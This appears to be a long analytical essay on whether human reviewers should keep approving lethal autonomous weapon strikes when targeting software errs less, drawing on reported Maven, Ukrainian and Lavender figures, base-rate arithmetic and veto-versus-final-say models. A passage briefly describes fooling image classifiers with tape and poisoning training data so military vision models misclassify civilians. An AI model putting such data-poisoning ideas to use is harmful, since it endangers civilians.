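# Human oversight of lethal autonomous weapons when the machine is more accurate than the reviewer

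## What does the choice between a human reviewer and a more accurate machine involve?

An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human input once someone has activated it. Diplomats, soldiers and philosophers have argued about such weapons for well over a decade. They disagree about a great deal, but *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) finds wide agreement that people should keep a role in the steps that lead to a killing. An obvious reason is that a person can catch the machine's mistakes. That reason weakens if the machine makes fewer mistakes than the person does.

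Suppose a drone's software marks a man crossing a village yard as an enemy fighter, and an operator at a distant base, watching the same video, must approve the shot before the drone can fire. In hypothetical tests, the software mistook 2 of every 100 civilians for fighters, while operators who watched the same footage mistook 5. Identifying a protected person or object as a lawful target is called a false positive, and missing a real fighter or taking him for a civilian is a false negative. More civilians may die if the army keeps the operator than if it lets the drone fire by itself, but without her, the drone will kill the man without anyone having looked at him and decided that he should die.

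As it stands, the drone is not an autonomous weapon, because it cannot fire until the operator agrees. It would become one if the approval step were removed. According to *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on how soldiers work with robots, the most cited definition of an autonomous weapon comes from a US Department of Defense directive. Lundgren and Wood (2026) quote it in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* as a system that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition does not require artificial intelligence, and Lundgren and Wood complain that it covers landmines as well as missile interceptors that armies have owned for decades.

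Autonomy changes how much the user of a weapon knows about the attack. *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a report by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), explains that a soldier with an ordinary weapon chooses a specific target at a specific place and time, such as an armoured vehicle now at a particular street corner. The user of an autonomous weapon supplies a technical description of a kind of target, an area and a period of time, and the weapon attacks whatever matches. The user therefore may not know what it will hit, or when or where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) also explains.

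People in the field describe the operator's role in relation to a loop, the cycle from finding a target to firing at it. A person in the loop must approve each attack. A person on the loop watches a weapon that attacks by itself, and can stop it. A person out of the loop has no role after activation. Usage varies in borderline cases. *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on military AI, calls on-the-loop weapons semi-autonomous, whereas the American definition counts a supervised weapon as autonomous if it can attack without the supervisor's input. *Warfare* also places the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome out of the loop, although a person may be able to intervene, because nobody can monitor and react at anything near the machine's speed.

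The loop terms don't specify how much the reviewer's judgment counts. Under a veto rule, an attack goes ahead only if both the machine and the reviewer identify a lawful target. The village operator works under this rule. She can stop the drone from firing, but she cannot make it fire at someone the software has marked as a civilian. A reviewer who is less accurate than the machine can still spare civilians it would have hit, though she will also let some fighters go. Under a final-say rule, her judgment replaces the machine's, whether she decides to attack or to refrain. If she then ignores the software, civilians face her error rate of 5 in 100 instead of the machine's 2 in 100.

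### What there is to be accurate about

A test of a weapon's accuracy needs a standard, and in war that standard is largely legal. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists the requirements of international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, for every attack. Distinction means attackers may aim only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. Proportionality prohibits an attack, even on a lawful target, if the expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the expected military advantage. Precautions in attack are the feasible steps attackers must take to verify a target and reduce civilian harm.

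The law also protects anyone who is hors de combat ("out of the fight") through surrender, capture, wounds or sickness. *Robots and respect* (Sparrow, 2016) gives the example of a seriously wounded soldier lying unconscious, away from his comrades. It is illegal to attack him even though he has had no chance to surrender, but a computer may struggle to tell him from a soldier lying in ambush.

The drone's error rate of 2 in 100 measures only how often the software mistakes civilians for fighters. It does not measure whether the software can judge proportionality, which, as Sparrow points out, depends on what destroying the target would achieve, what other means are available, and whether there will be another chance to attack it. A machine could therefore identify fighters more accurately than the operator and still do worse at the rest of the job.

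A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and that others can fairly hold responsible for what it does. A normal adult is a moral agent, but a small child and the drone are not. Lundgren and Wood distinguish between making choices, which people do, and executing processes, which is all that machines have done so far. An engineer who calls a machine autonomous means only that it carries out a task without anyone directing it at the time.

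### The argument for removing the reviewer

The case against the village operator is short:

1. Civilians should face the lowest risk that the attacking force can feasibly arrange.
2. The machine acting alone puts them at the lowest risk.
3. So the attacking force should remove the reviewer.

Anyone who believes that only a moral agent may decide to kill must reject the conclusion that the machine should act without a reviewer. They must then argue either that the machine alone is not the safest option or that civilians' claim to the lowest feasible risk has limits.

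The claim that the machine alone is safest is a factual one, and its defenders sometimes offer too little support for it. Sparrow's main opponent, the roboticist Ronald Arkin, expects robots to behave better than soldiers because they can be designed to accept more danger before firing, will have better sensors, and won't be swayed by fear or anger. Even if he is right, he is comparing a robot with a soldier, while the village case requires comparing a robot alone with a robot that a person can stop. That comparison requires evidence on how well machines and people identify lawful targets, a way to calculate the combined accuracy of two fallible judgments, and evidence on what reviewers do in practice. Some reviewers accept the machine's advice when it is wrong (automation bias) and some reject it when it is right (algorithm aversion), and either habit can make a check less effective in practice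 than in theory.

The argument needs a strong version of the duty to expose civilians to the lowest feasible risk, in which nothing can outweigh a reduction in risk. The philosopher Bradley Strawser has defended a related principle on behalf of soldiers, that a military is obliged to use drones instead of crewed aircraft for a just action if it can do so without a significant loss of capability. Some readers worried that this would also justify autonomous weapons. *The moral case for the development of autonomous weapon systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) reports Strawser's answer that strong enough opposing moral reasons can override the principle. The same might be true of the duty to civilians.

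Sparrow goes further and rejects the comparison with soldiers. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse himself by pointing to comrades who kill three. Sparrow suggests that when innocent lives are at stake, the right standard may be perfection, and that only someone who considers nothing but the number of civilian deaths could defend fielding a machine that will predictably break the rules. Simpson and Müller disagree. They argue, from a view about when people may impose risks on one another, that some lethal malfunctions could be permissible. Sparrow's example also fits the village case poorly, because it concerns negligence, and an operator who carefully studies a blurred image and misreads it has not been negligent. The army there can choose between two imperfect arrangements or hold its fire. Just-war theorists have to settle how much a lower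 death toll counts in that choice. A parallel question in the law of armed conflict is whether "feasible precautions" means using the most accurate method available or presupposes a person who applies them.

The rival premise has its own difficulty, because someone always decides something, as the commander did in choosing to activate the drone. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* describes growing agreement that people can exercise their judgment before deployment. On that reading, a moral agent has in a sense decided to kill even when the drone fires alone, and the dilemma disappears. The ICRC rejects this reading as too loose. It holds that there must be a direct connection between a person's reasons for activating the weapon in the particular circumstances and the attack that follows, so it is not enough that people developed, deployed and activated the weapon. The ICRC does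 not specify how direct the connection must be.

Whether the stricter reading is worth civilian lives depends partly on what is lost when no moral agent makes the decision, and partly on whether anyone can fairly answer for a wrongful death that no person approved. If nobody can, there is a responsibility gap. Surveys can show whether people still want a human decision after learning that the machine errs less, though a majority could be wrong. States also demand meaningful human control, which roughly means that people understand and influence a weapon's attacks enough to answer for the results. Treaty talks continue, and *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (Anews, 2026) reports that states agreed in November 2026 to spend two more years developing an instrument.

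### Objections that accuracy could answer, and others

Much of the opposition to autonomous weapons would no longer apply if the machines became good enough. The ICRC distinguishes contingent objections, which rest on the present limits of technology, from principled objections, which hold whatever the technology can do. An objection is principled if it would still apply to a drone that never misidentified anyone.

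The machine errors Sparrow lists depend on the state of the technology. A weapon that targets armed men has to tell a rifle from a metal tube or a folded umbrella. It also has to allow for places where men carry guns as a matter of honour, and for old tanks that now stand in playgrounds. Sparrow thought in 2016 that computers would not manage this in city fighting against insurgents or infantry for the foreseeable future, in part because judging proportionality seemed to him to require human-level general intelligence. That forecast needs checking against today's systems, and he would presumably agree, since this objection is about what machines can do.

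Campaigners often don't separate the two sorts of concern. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, warns in one sentence of indiscriminate attacks, algorithmic bias and the erosion of accountability. Better software could reduce the first two, but it would not by itself ensure that there is a person to hold accountable.

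The ICRC gives a clearer example of something accuracy cannot supply. A machine attacks a man who matches the description of an enemy combatant, but a person can decide not to, even when she has correctly identified him as a lawful target. A false-positive rate does not record this restraint, and a strict tally of identification errors might even count it as a failure. Sparrow makes a similar point in his principled objection. Drawing on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, he argues that even in war a killer must relate to the victim in some way as one person to another and acknowledge the facts about him that make him open to attack, which a machine cannot do however reliable it is.

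Sparrow concedes that the argument is strongest when the robot is treated as the killer. If the robot is only a tool with which a commander kills, whether its use shows disrespect depends largely on convention. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins remark that critics have struggled to explain why death by machine should differ morally from death at a human combatant's hands. They also ask whether the usual worries apply equally to long-distance weapons that people guide. Growing distance from the battlefield, which the ICRC lists among the principled concerns, plainly applies to both. The village operator is already far away, so distance gives no reason to keep her.

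A contingent objection rests on doubt that the machine is safer, so test results can answer it. A principled objection can stand even if every test result is accepted, though it may still be outweighed if the moral harm it is based on is real but smaller than the value of the civilian lives at stake.

### Weapons aimed at people and weapons aimed at things

The ICRC considers the type of target perhaps the most important circumstance. The autonomous weapons it knew of in 2018 were mostly defences against incoming missiles, rockets and shells, along with some loitering munitions, which circle an area until they find something to strike. Armies had also deployed sentry guns that could identify people, but as far as the ICRC knew, these still needed human authorisation to fire. The evidence since then is less clear, and Anews notes that public information does not always establish how far people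 took part in a given attack.

The dilemma hardly arises with an incoming missile, because nobody is aboard and a reviewer who needs several seconds may let it through. Lundgren and Wood observe that falling debris can still kill people, though those people were not the target. The ICRC's concerns about dignity and responsibility are strongest for weapons that target people directly. Anews reports that after the November talks the ICRC again urged states to prohibit those weapons and unpredictable ones, and to restrict other autonomous weapons.

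Machines are most likely to outperform a reviewer where targets have distinctive radar or heat signatures and few civilians are nearby, as in fighting between submarines or aircraft. But the demand for a human decision is strongest for the man in the yard, who will be much harder for a machine to classify. Crewed tanks and warships fall in between. Lundgren and Wood think that aiming at a vehicle greatly simplifies the moral and legal questions, even when the people inside die. Sparrow accepts that a machine might identify such targets more reliably than a person would, but still finds something wrong with letting it attack. If he is right, a tank crew in open country is a better test of the dilemma than the village, because the machine may well be more accurate than the reviewer there.

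## Are machines more accurate than people at identifying lawful targets?

In the best-known test of a military algorithm against trained people, the people were more accurate. The algorithm was from Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense started in 2017 to identify objects such as vehicles in drone video, and later in satellite images. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of a 2024 Bloomberg report, says Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with about 84% for analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026).

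Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a claim that Project Maven's software was about 80% accurate a week into its first combat trials. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on the project, reports that more than half of the software's early detections were wrong. Neither account explains what counted as a correct identification, so both could be true. Software that finds 80 of 100 trucks and also marks 100 rocks and sheds as trucks has found 80% of the trucks, but 100 of its 180 detections are wrong.

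The 2024 comparison is also getting old. Military Times was still relying on it in March 2026, during the US war with Iran, and no newer head-to-head test seems to be public. Image-recognition software has improved since then, so 60% is a poor guide to what Maven can do today. Shelby Pierson used to direct analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the US agency that runs much of Maven. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026) complains that analysts treat software as merely advisory "even when models outperform human-only workflows". She is in a position to know, but she is arguing for wider adoption and gives no test result to support the claim.

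Officials have since published mostly speed figures. In an interview for The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*, Vice Admiral Whitworth, then head of the same agency, reported an 80% improvement over a year in latency, the delay before the software returns its detections, but gave no accuracy figure. UNN's *The Ministry of Defense stated that AI saves up to 90%* reports that Ukraine's defence ministry credits AI with saving analysts up to 90% of the time they spend searching photos and videos. UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?* advertises detection of Russian hardware in 2.2 seconds. Faster searching lets an army examine far more images, which could turn up civilians as well as targets, but these figures don't measure how often the software is wrong.

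### Hit rates in Ukraine

Ukrainian drone makers and officials publish more numbers, but these mostly concern whether a drone hits a target that a pilot has already chosen. RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* describes the country's first large official test of automatic guidance against moving ground targets, in 2026. Each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, lock on to a moving target from more than 500 metres away, and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Six of the seven companies made the required two hits within three attempts. The test did not require the drones to distinguish military trucks from civilian ones.

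Even so, automatic guidance brings a large military gain. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* puts the success rate of drone strikes at 10 to 20% under manual control and 70 to 80% with autonomous navigation, because jamming and inexperienced pilots ruin so many manual flights. Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025) relays a similar claim of 80%, but reports that human pilots were still better. The software had trouble following soldiers through woodland and couldn't pick out weak points such as the thin armour at the back of a Russian tank's turret.

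Accounts conflict on how well the software recognises targets. According to CSIS, the average recognition range in combat has grown from 300 metres to about a kilometre, and the software can recognise targets despite decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye. Ihor Matviyuk, whose company Aero Center builds semi-autonomous drones for the front, told Military Times that automatic targeting detects fewer than half of targets because they are all still camouflaged. He would use it in big offensives, where targets are in the open. His company leaves the final strike to an operator, as does every other Ukrainian drone maker the outlet interviewed. The two accounts may concern different software, and without a common test there is no way to tell which is more typical.

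In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that automatic target recognition has also not succeeded on the autonomous drones the US is building. After training on a huge amount of data from the Indo-Pacific, the software could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. Some people in the programme think that might be good enough at sea. They would declare an area of sea hostile, give civilian ships time to leave, and let the weapon attack whatever remained, even if it couldn't tell which ship it had found. Under that plan, people would do most of the work of separating civilian ships from military targets before launch, so the machine's task would be much easier.

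Armies may already be using autonomous weapons without better results. Katola (2026) reports in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* that Ukrainian investigators found an Nvidia computer module in the drone's wreckage, with unencrypted object-recognition code that was still readable. A single strike can't establish an error rate, but if the investigators are right, Russia is using a weapon that chooses its own targets, and nobody outside its forces knows how often it picks the wrong one.

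### Why test scores don't carry over to battle

The simplest reason is that the battlefield doesn't look like the training images. According to *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, the models' success rate fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine, the software performed poorly in snow and on Russian tanks whose turrets had blown off. Engineers can fix this by retraining the models on new images. In her conversation with Bateman, Manson describes staff gathering new satellite images and retraining the algorithms overnight, after which the software began to find the tanks heading for Kyiv.

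Operators may not notice when targeting software becomes less accurate, because it may give no warning. In 2021, an experimental US Air Force system reported 90% confidence but was right only about 25% of the time in real conditions, according to Military Times. General Daniel Simpson, who described the results, blamed the training data. An operator who saw only the confidence score would have had no reason to doubt the system. People also see badly in snow, and the published Maven figures don't include analysts' accuracy in bad weather, so the gap between people and software in those conditions might be wider or narrower than in the headline figures.

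An enemy can also cause errors on purpose. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal attacks, describes an experiment in which strips of tape on a stop sign made image-recognition software read it as a speed limit sign. An enemy who could tamper with training data might teach a model to mistake civilian vehicles for military ones. Soldiers can be tricked too, but many copies of a weapon may share the same model, so a trick that works once could work on all of them until engineers fix the model. Drones sometimes make mistakes without enemy interference. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes footage from January 2024 of a Russian Lancet drone that locked on to an armoured vehicle and then swerved at the last moment into a pile of debris.

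Every accuracy test also needs a record of the right answers, which engineers call ground truth, and in war that record can be wrong. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Counts of the dead differ, with Military Times giving at least 168, from UN and Iranian officials, and Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* giving 123 children. The school stood on land that had once been inside a Revolutionary Guard compound. A wall had separated the two for about ten years, and the school had its own website, but the US target database still listed a military site. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that an analyst had noted the changes in 2019, but in a tool with no link to that database.

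AI's role is less clear. The US military was using the Maven Smart System, a platform that combines intelligence from many sources, and hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* cautions that nothing made public so far establishes that AI chose the school. The Pentagon has not released its full investigation, but officials involved in it said some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, according to Hindustan Times. Palantir, which makes Maven, denies responsibility for the underlying data or for spotting its flaws.

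Whatever the investigation concludes, anyone who had scored software against that database would have marked "military site" as the correct answer for the school. The missiles' precision did not protect the school. A former US Navy pilot who became a professor of robotics had argued in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that a Tomahawk is much more accurate than a pilot against fixed, well-mapped targets, and errs only when people pick the wrong target or enter it incorrectly. That may well be true, but accuracy in delivering a warhead to a place does not establish who is in the building.

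Finally, the labels used in tests usually differ from the law's categories. Testers can measure how well a model finds armed men, but an armed man may be a policeman, a herder guarding his animals or a fighter trying to surrender. The legal rule of distinction depends on facts about him that one image may not show. Whitworth told Defense One (2025) that telling combatants from non-combatants takes several layers of data. Even identifying objects is difficult. He told The Cipher Brief that a traveller's face fills about 80% of an airport passport camera's view, while the object his analysts want fills about 0.02% of a satellite image. Pierson adds that an analyst can often stop at "tank", but someone choosing a target may need to know whether it is a T-72 or a T-90.

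An analyst looking at the same image can't tell whether the armed man is a policeman either. A fair comparison would give people and software the same information, ask both whether the man is a lawful target, and check their answers against independently established facts. The public figures fall well short of this standard.

### How many of the people it flags are combatants?

Suppose someone did run that test, and the machine detected 95% of combatants and wrongly flagged only 2% of civilians, the same false-positive rate as the drone in the village. An army then uses the machine in two places, each with 1,000 people. There are 100 combatants in the first place and 10 in the second.

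| | 100 combatants, 900 civilians | 10 combatants, 990 civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Combatants flagged (95%) | 95 | 9.5 |
| Civilians flagged (2%) | 18 | 19.8 |
| Share of flagged people who are combatants | 84% | 32% |

The fractions are averages over many such places. The machine's error rates are the same in both columns, but in the second, two out of three people it marks for attack are civilians. Civilians so outnumber combatants there that 2% of the civilians are more people than 95% of the combatants. If *p* is the share of combatants in the population (the base rate), *s* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of people marked for attack who are combatants is *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

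The machine would have to flag only about 1 in 550 civilians in the second place, instead of 1 in 50, to get back to 84%. Overall accuracy would not reveal the problem, because the machine classifies about 98% of the people there correctly. Software that never flagged anybody would score 99%.

The village operator would do worse than the machine. If she also detected 95% of combatants but flagged 5% of civilians, only 68% of the people she marked at the first location would be combatants, and only 16% at the second. The machine is better than the operator at both locations, but that doesn't make it good enough to use by itself at the second. An army that compares only error rates could easily miss this, and civilians are most at risk where combatants are rare.

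Similar confusion surrounds Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that the army approved its wide use after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found it about 90% accurate in identifying people affiliated with Hamas. On that account, 90% is the share of marked people whom the checkers considered affiliated, not the share of militants the system found. It also doesn't show that 90% were lawful targets, because Hamas also governed Gaza and some people with ties to it did no fighting. If the rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 had no such tie.

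The Israeli military described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources. It denied that Lavender was a list of people approved for attack and denied using AI to identify militants. If that is true, the 90% figure never measured how well a machine selects targets. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) think that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide on a strike were probably wrong, and that the military's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders were willing to accept. That would matter for any accuracy claim, because a system's error rates depend partly on the confidence threshold people choose. With a lower threshold, it flags more militants and more civilians.

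### Mistakes by people and by machines

Accidents show what kinds of mistakes machines and people make, but they can't supply an error rate, because nobody counts correct attacks in the same way. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed its two crew. The system had classified the plane as an incoming missile. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, which draws on a study by John Hawley, the operator had less than ten seconds to respond. The Army then told Patriot crews to keep their launchers on standby, so that firing would require a deliberate human step. Days later, an officer who meant only to prepare ordered launchers to ready status. He didn't know, or forgot, that this would trigger an attack automatically. The battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, which the system had also classified as a missile,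 and killed the pilot.

Iran Air Flight 655 is the usual example of the opposite failure. In July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down the airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. That claim goes further than the US Navy's findings. The ship's recorded data showed a plane climbing and sending a civilian transponder code, while crew members reported a military code and a descending F-14 fighter. The data were correct, but Aegis did not label the plane an airliner. The crew had to work that out from the readings, and under stress they got it wrong. The case is good evidence that a crew can misread accurate sensors, but weaker evidence that a machine would have made the right decision by itself.

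People also make such mistakes with their own eyes. In 1994 two American F-15 pilots mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq for Iraqi Hinds and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. According to Technology and Society, one investigation counted 130 human errors behind the accident. Cases like this make Arkin's prediction that robots will outperform soldiers more plausible. Kraus reports that a Maven team member who had witnessed a friendly-fire incident in 2011 told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human", but the Patriot's record is a reason to doubt that.

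People can misidentify a target even after watching it for hours. On 29 August 2021, as US forces were leaving Afghanistan, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Analysts had followed a white Toyota for about eight hours and concluded that its driver was preparing an attack for Islamic State. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group, and the containers in his car probably held water. The Air Force general who reviewed the strike blamed confirmation bias and poor communication, and found no violation of the law of war.

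Maven played no part in the strike. One member of its team claimed afterwards that the ten would have lived if the project had not suffered delays in putting AI on military drone feeds. Kraus writes that the team member blamed these delays on resistance at Google. It is hard to see how he could know that the ten would have lived. Software that correctly labelled a car, a man and some containers would not have corrected the analysts' main mistake, which was about what Ahmadi intended. However, the review found that a child was visible in the video about two minutes before the launch. If software had pointed out the child, the crew might have held its fire. Early Maven software had once detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed.

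## When does a less accurate reviewer still improve the decision?

A reviewer who identifies targets less accurately than the machine can still reduce wrongful killings, as long as the two make different mistakes. Take again the place with 100 combatants and 900 civilians, and the machine that detects 95% of the combatants and wrongly flags 2% of the civilians. Its reviewer is clearly worse. She detects 85% of combatants and mistakes 8% of civilians for combatants, four times the machine's rate. The outcome depends heavily on how the army combines the two judgments:

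| Arrangement | Combatants attacked | Civilians attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 95 | 18 |
| Final-say rule | 85 | 72 |
| Veto rule, independent errors | 81 | 1.4 |
| Veto rule, reviewer approves the same 18 civilians | 81 | 18 |
| Veto rule, reviewer defers nine times in ten | 94 | 16 |

Under the final-say rule, the army's error rates are the reviewer's. Under the veto rule, her judgment matters only for the people the machine has flagged. If her errors are independent of the machine's, so that she is no more likely to misjudge a civilian because the machine has done so, she approves 85% of the 95 combatants and 8% of the 18 civilians. Her vetoes prevent more than nine in ten of the wrongful killings but let 14 combatants escape attack.

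Most of her mistakes do no harm under the veto rule. Of the 72 civilians she would attack if she had the final say, the machine had correctly left about 71 alone. Letting her overrule the machine's decisions not to attack gains the army only about four of the five combatants it had missed. A politician who promises that a human will always have the last word could mean either rule, but in this example giving her the final say would lead to 50 times as many civilian deaths as giving her only a veto.

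The machine can also serve as a check on the reviewer. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021) describes an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents in which military forces harmed civilians. Human error caused the vast majority of these incidents. The attackers either missed signs that civilians were present or mistook civilians for combatants. An army worried about such errors has a reason to let software block an attack, even if it opposes letting software start one.

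### How many civilians a veto must save

A veto is worth having if the civilians it saves, weighted by the cost of a wrongful killing, outweigh the combatants it spares. Let *C* be the number of combatants the machine flags (95) and *V* the number of civilians it flags (18). The reviewer refuses to attack a share *r* of those combatants (15%) and a share *q* of those civilians. One wrongful killing counts as much as *w* missed combatants. The veto saves *qV* civilians and spares *rC* combatants, so it helps when

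*wqV* > *rC*, or equivalently *q* > *rC* / (*wV*).

Here *rC* is 14.25. If a wrongful killing and a missed combatant count equally, the reviewer has to catch more than 14.25 of the 18 civilians, or 79%, for the veto to be worth having. If her errors are independent of the machine's, she catches 92%, so the veto helps slightly. If a wrongful killing counts five times as much, she needs to catch only 16%, or about three of the 18.

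The formula uses the reviewer's accuracy on the people the machine has flagged, not her accuracy across the whole population, so testing reviewers on a random sample of people measures the wrong thing. A reviewer who mistook one civilian in five for a combatant, ten times the machine's rate, would still barely pass if both kinds of error were weighted equally, provided that her errors were independent of the machine's and she approved 85% of combatants.

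*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) examines much the same choice in companies, comparing a firm in which two managers must both approve a project with one in which either can approve it alone. The firm should require both approvals if the projects the managers disagree on lose money on average. In the example, the reviewer objects to about 31 of the people the machine flags, 14 of them combatants and 17 civilians, so attacking all 31 would kill more civilians than combatants. Sah and Stiglitz also found that a second review is worth more when bad projects are more common or more costly. Similarly, where only 10 people in 1,000 are combatants, the reviewer needs to catch just 7% of the machine's false positives to improve the decision at equal weights.

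An army could make the machine more cautious without a reviewer by raising the confidence level at which it flags anyone and accepting that it will miss more combatants. The veto should therefore be compared with a machine set to attack the same 81 combatants. If that machine hit only one civilian, the reviewer would add nothing. But a higher threshold would still leave the civilians whom the machine classifies as combatants with high confidence, and a reviewer whose errors are independent of the machine's would catch most of them. Only a test of both arrangements on the same people could show which is better for a particular weapon.

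### When the machine and the reviewer make the same mistakes

The assumption that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the machine's is a strong one. She would misjudge 72 of the 900 civilians if she saw them all, and those 72 could include all 18 whom the machine flags. Her error rate would still be 8%, but her veto would save none of the 18. The veto would also still block 14 valid attacks if her mistakes about combatants remained independent of the machine's.

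A reviewer may be unable to catch the machine's mistake if both rely on the same camera. Devitt and colleagues point out that a pilot using an infrared sensor may not be able to see the coloured marking on a hospital. Software that analyses the same infrared picture can't see it either, so a second look at the picture won't help. A shared database can cause the same problem if it is out of date, as the US target list was for the school in Minab.

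Some research suggests that people and machines err differently, though not independently. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, had 145 people and several image-recognition programs identify animals, vehicles and household objects in distorted pictures. They estimated the correlation between the judgments of a person and a program at around 0.4, compared with around 0.7 for two people and 0.65 to 0.75 for two programs. Adding a person to a program sometimes improved accuracy more than adding a second program, even when every program was more accurate than the person, but only if the person and the program were close in accuracy. The finding is also weaker support for a veto than it seems, because the researchers compared mixed pairs with other pairs, while the army in the example is choosing between a pair and one machine.

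*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a very different task. Groups of three people judged test items on AI safety and were right 62.5% of the time, while an AI model judging the same items was right 65.3% of the time. Always knowing which of the two to believe would have raised accuracy to 78 or 79%. The correlation between their errors was 0.41, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means the same.

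A correlation of 0.41 would leave the veto with little or no benefit in the worked example. If it applied to mistakes about civilians, the reviewer would approve 15 or 16 of the machine's 18 false positives and save two or three people. That would roughly break even at five to one and fall far short at equal weights, where a correlation of only about 0.07 would cancel the benefit. The machine and the reviewer both rarely misjudge civilians, so even a weak tendency to err on the same people greatly reduces how many of the 18 she catches. The figure of 0.41 comes from people judging written items and may not hold for drone video, so an army that wants to rely on a veto would need to measure the correlation in its own system.

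Errors can also be negatively correlated, so that the reviewer is especially good where the machine is bad. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) prove that a decision-maker can then combine the reviewer's and machine's judgments in a way that guarantees an improvement. Training could aim for this by teaching reviewers when their machine tends to fail.

Shared errors also make agreement misleading. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that extra information never hurts an ideal reasoner but can make decisions worse when people treat related signals as independent. Suppose the reviewer approves the same 18 civilians as the machine, and a commander wrongly believes her errors are independent of the machine's. He will think 98% of the people both approved are combatants, when the true figure is 82%, slightly lower than the 84%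 for the machine alone. If that false confidence leads him to use a larger bomb or skip another check, adding the reviewer will have made the decision worse.

Deference reduces the benefit and the drawback of a veto in equal proportion. A reviewer who approves nine in ten of the machine's choices without judging them, and judges the rest independently, saves about 1.7 civilians and spares 1.4 combatants, a tenth of what she would if she judged every choice. A veto that was worth having is still worth having, but it changes few outcomes. How often real reviewers defer is a question for experiments. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, modeled how much a person contributes to the outcomes of such a system mathematically, and found that the contribution is often low even when the person has a major role. In this example,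 the weapon cannot fire without the reviewer's approval, but the outcome for 110 of the 113 people it flags would be the same without her.

### The argument for following the better judge

A standard result in voting theory seems to contradict the case for a veto. The economists Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decisions*, worked out the best way to combine yes-or-no judgments from people of unequal skill. If the judges err independently, if both answers are equally likely to begin with, and if both kinds of mistake cost the same, each judge's vote should have a weight of

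ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)),

where *p* is the probability that the judge is right and ln is the natural logarithm. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, derive the same weights.

In a simplified version of the example, the machine judges 95% of people correctly and the reviewer 85%, whether the person is a combatant or a civilian. Their votes then have weights of 2.94 and 1.73. The machine's vote wins whenever they disagree, so the army should follow the machine and ignore the reviewer. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) gives the calculation for two judges. The pair decides correctly when both are right or when only the better judge is right. The probability of that is *p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁(1 − *p*₂), which equals *p*₁, the accuracy of the better judge alone.

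Even under these assumptions, people can still help a more accurate machine. Two reviewers who are each right 85% of the time have a combined weight of 3.47, enough to outvote the machine when they agree. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan (2017) state in *Are Two Better than One?* that, in general, a majority of three beats the best judge if any two of their weights add up to more than the third. In this case the majority would be right 96.5% of the time, compared with 95% for the machine. The gain again requires independent errors, which are unlikely if the two reviewers watch the same screen side by side.

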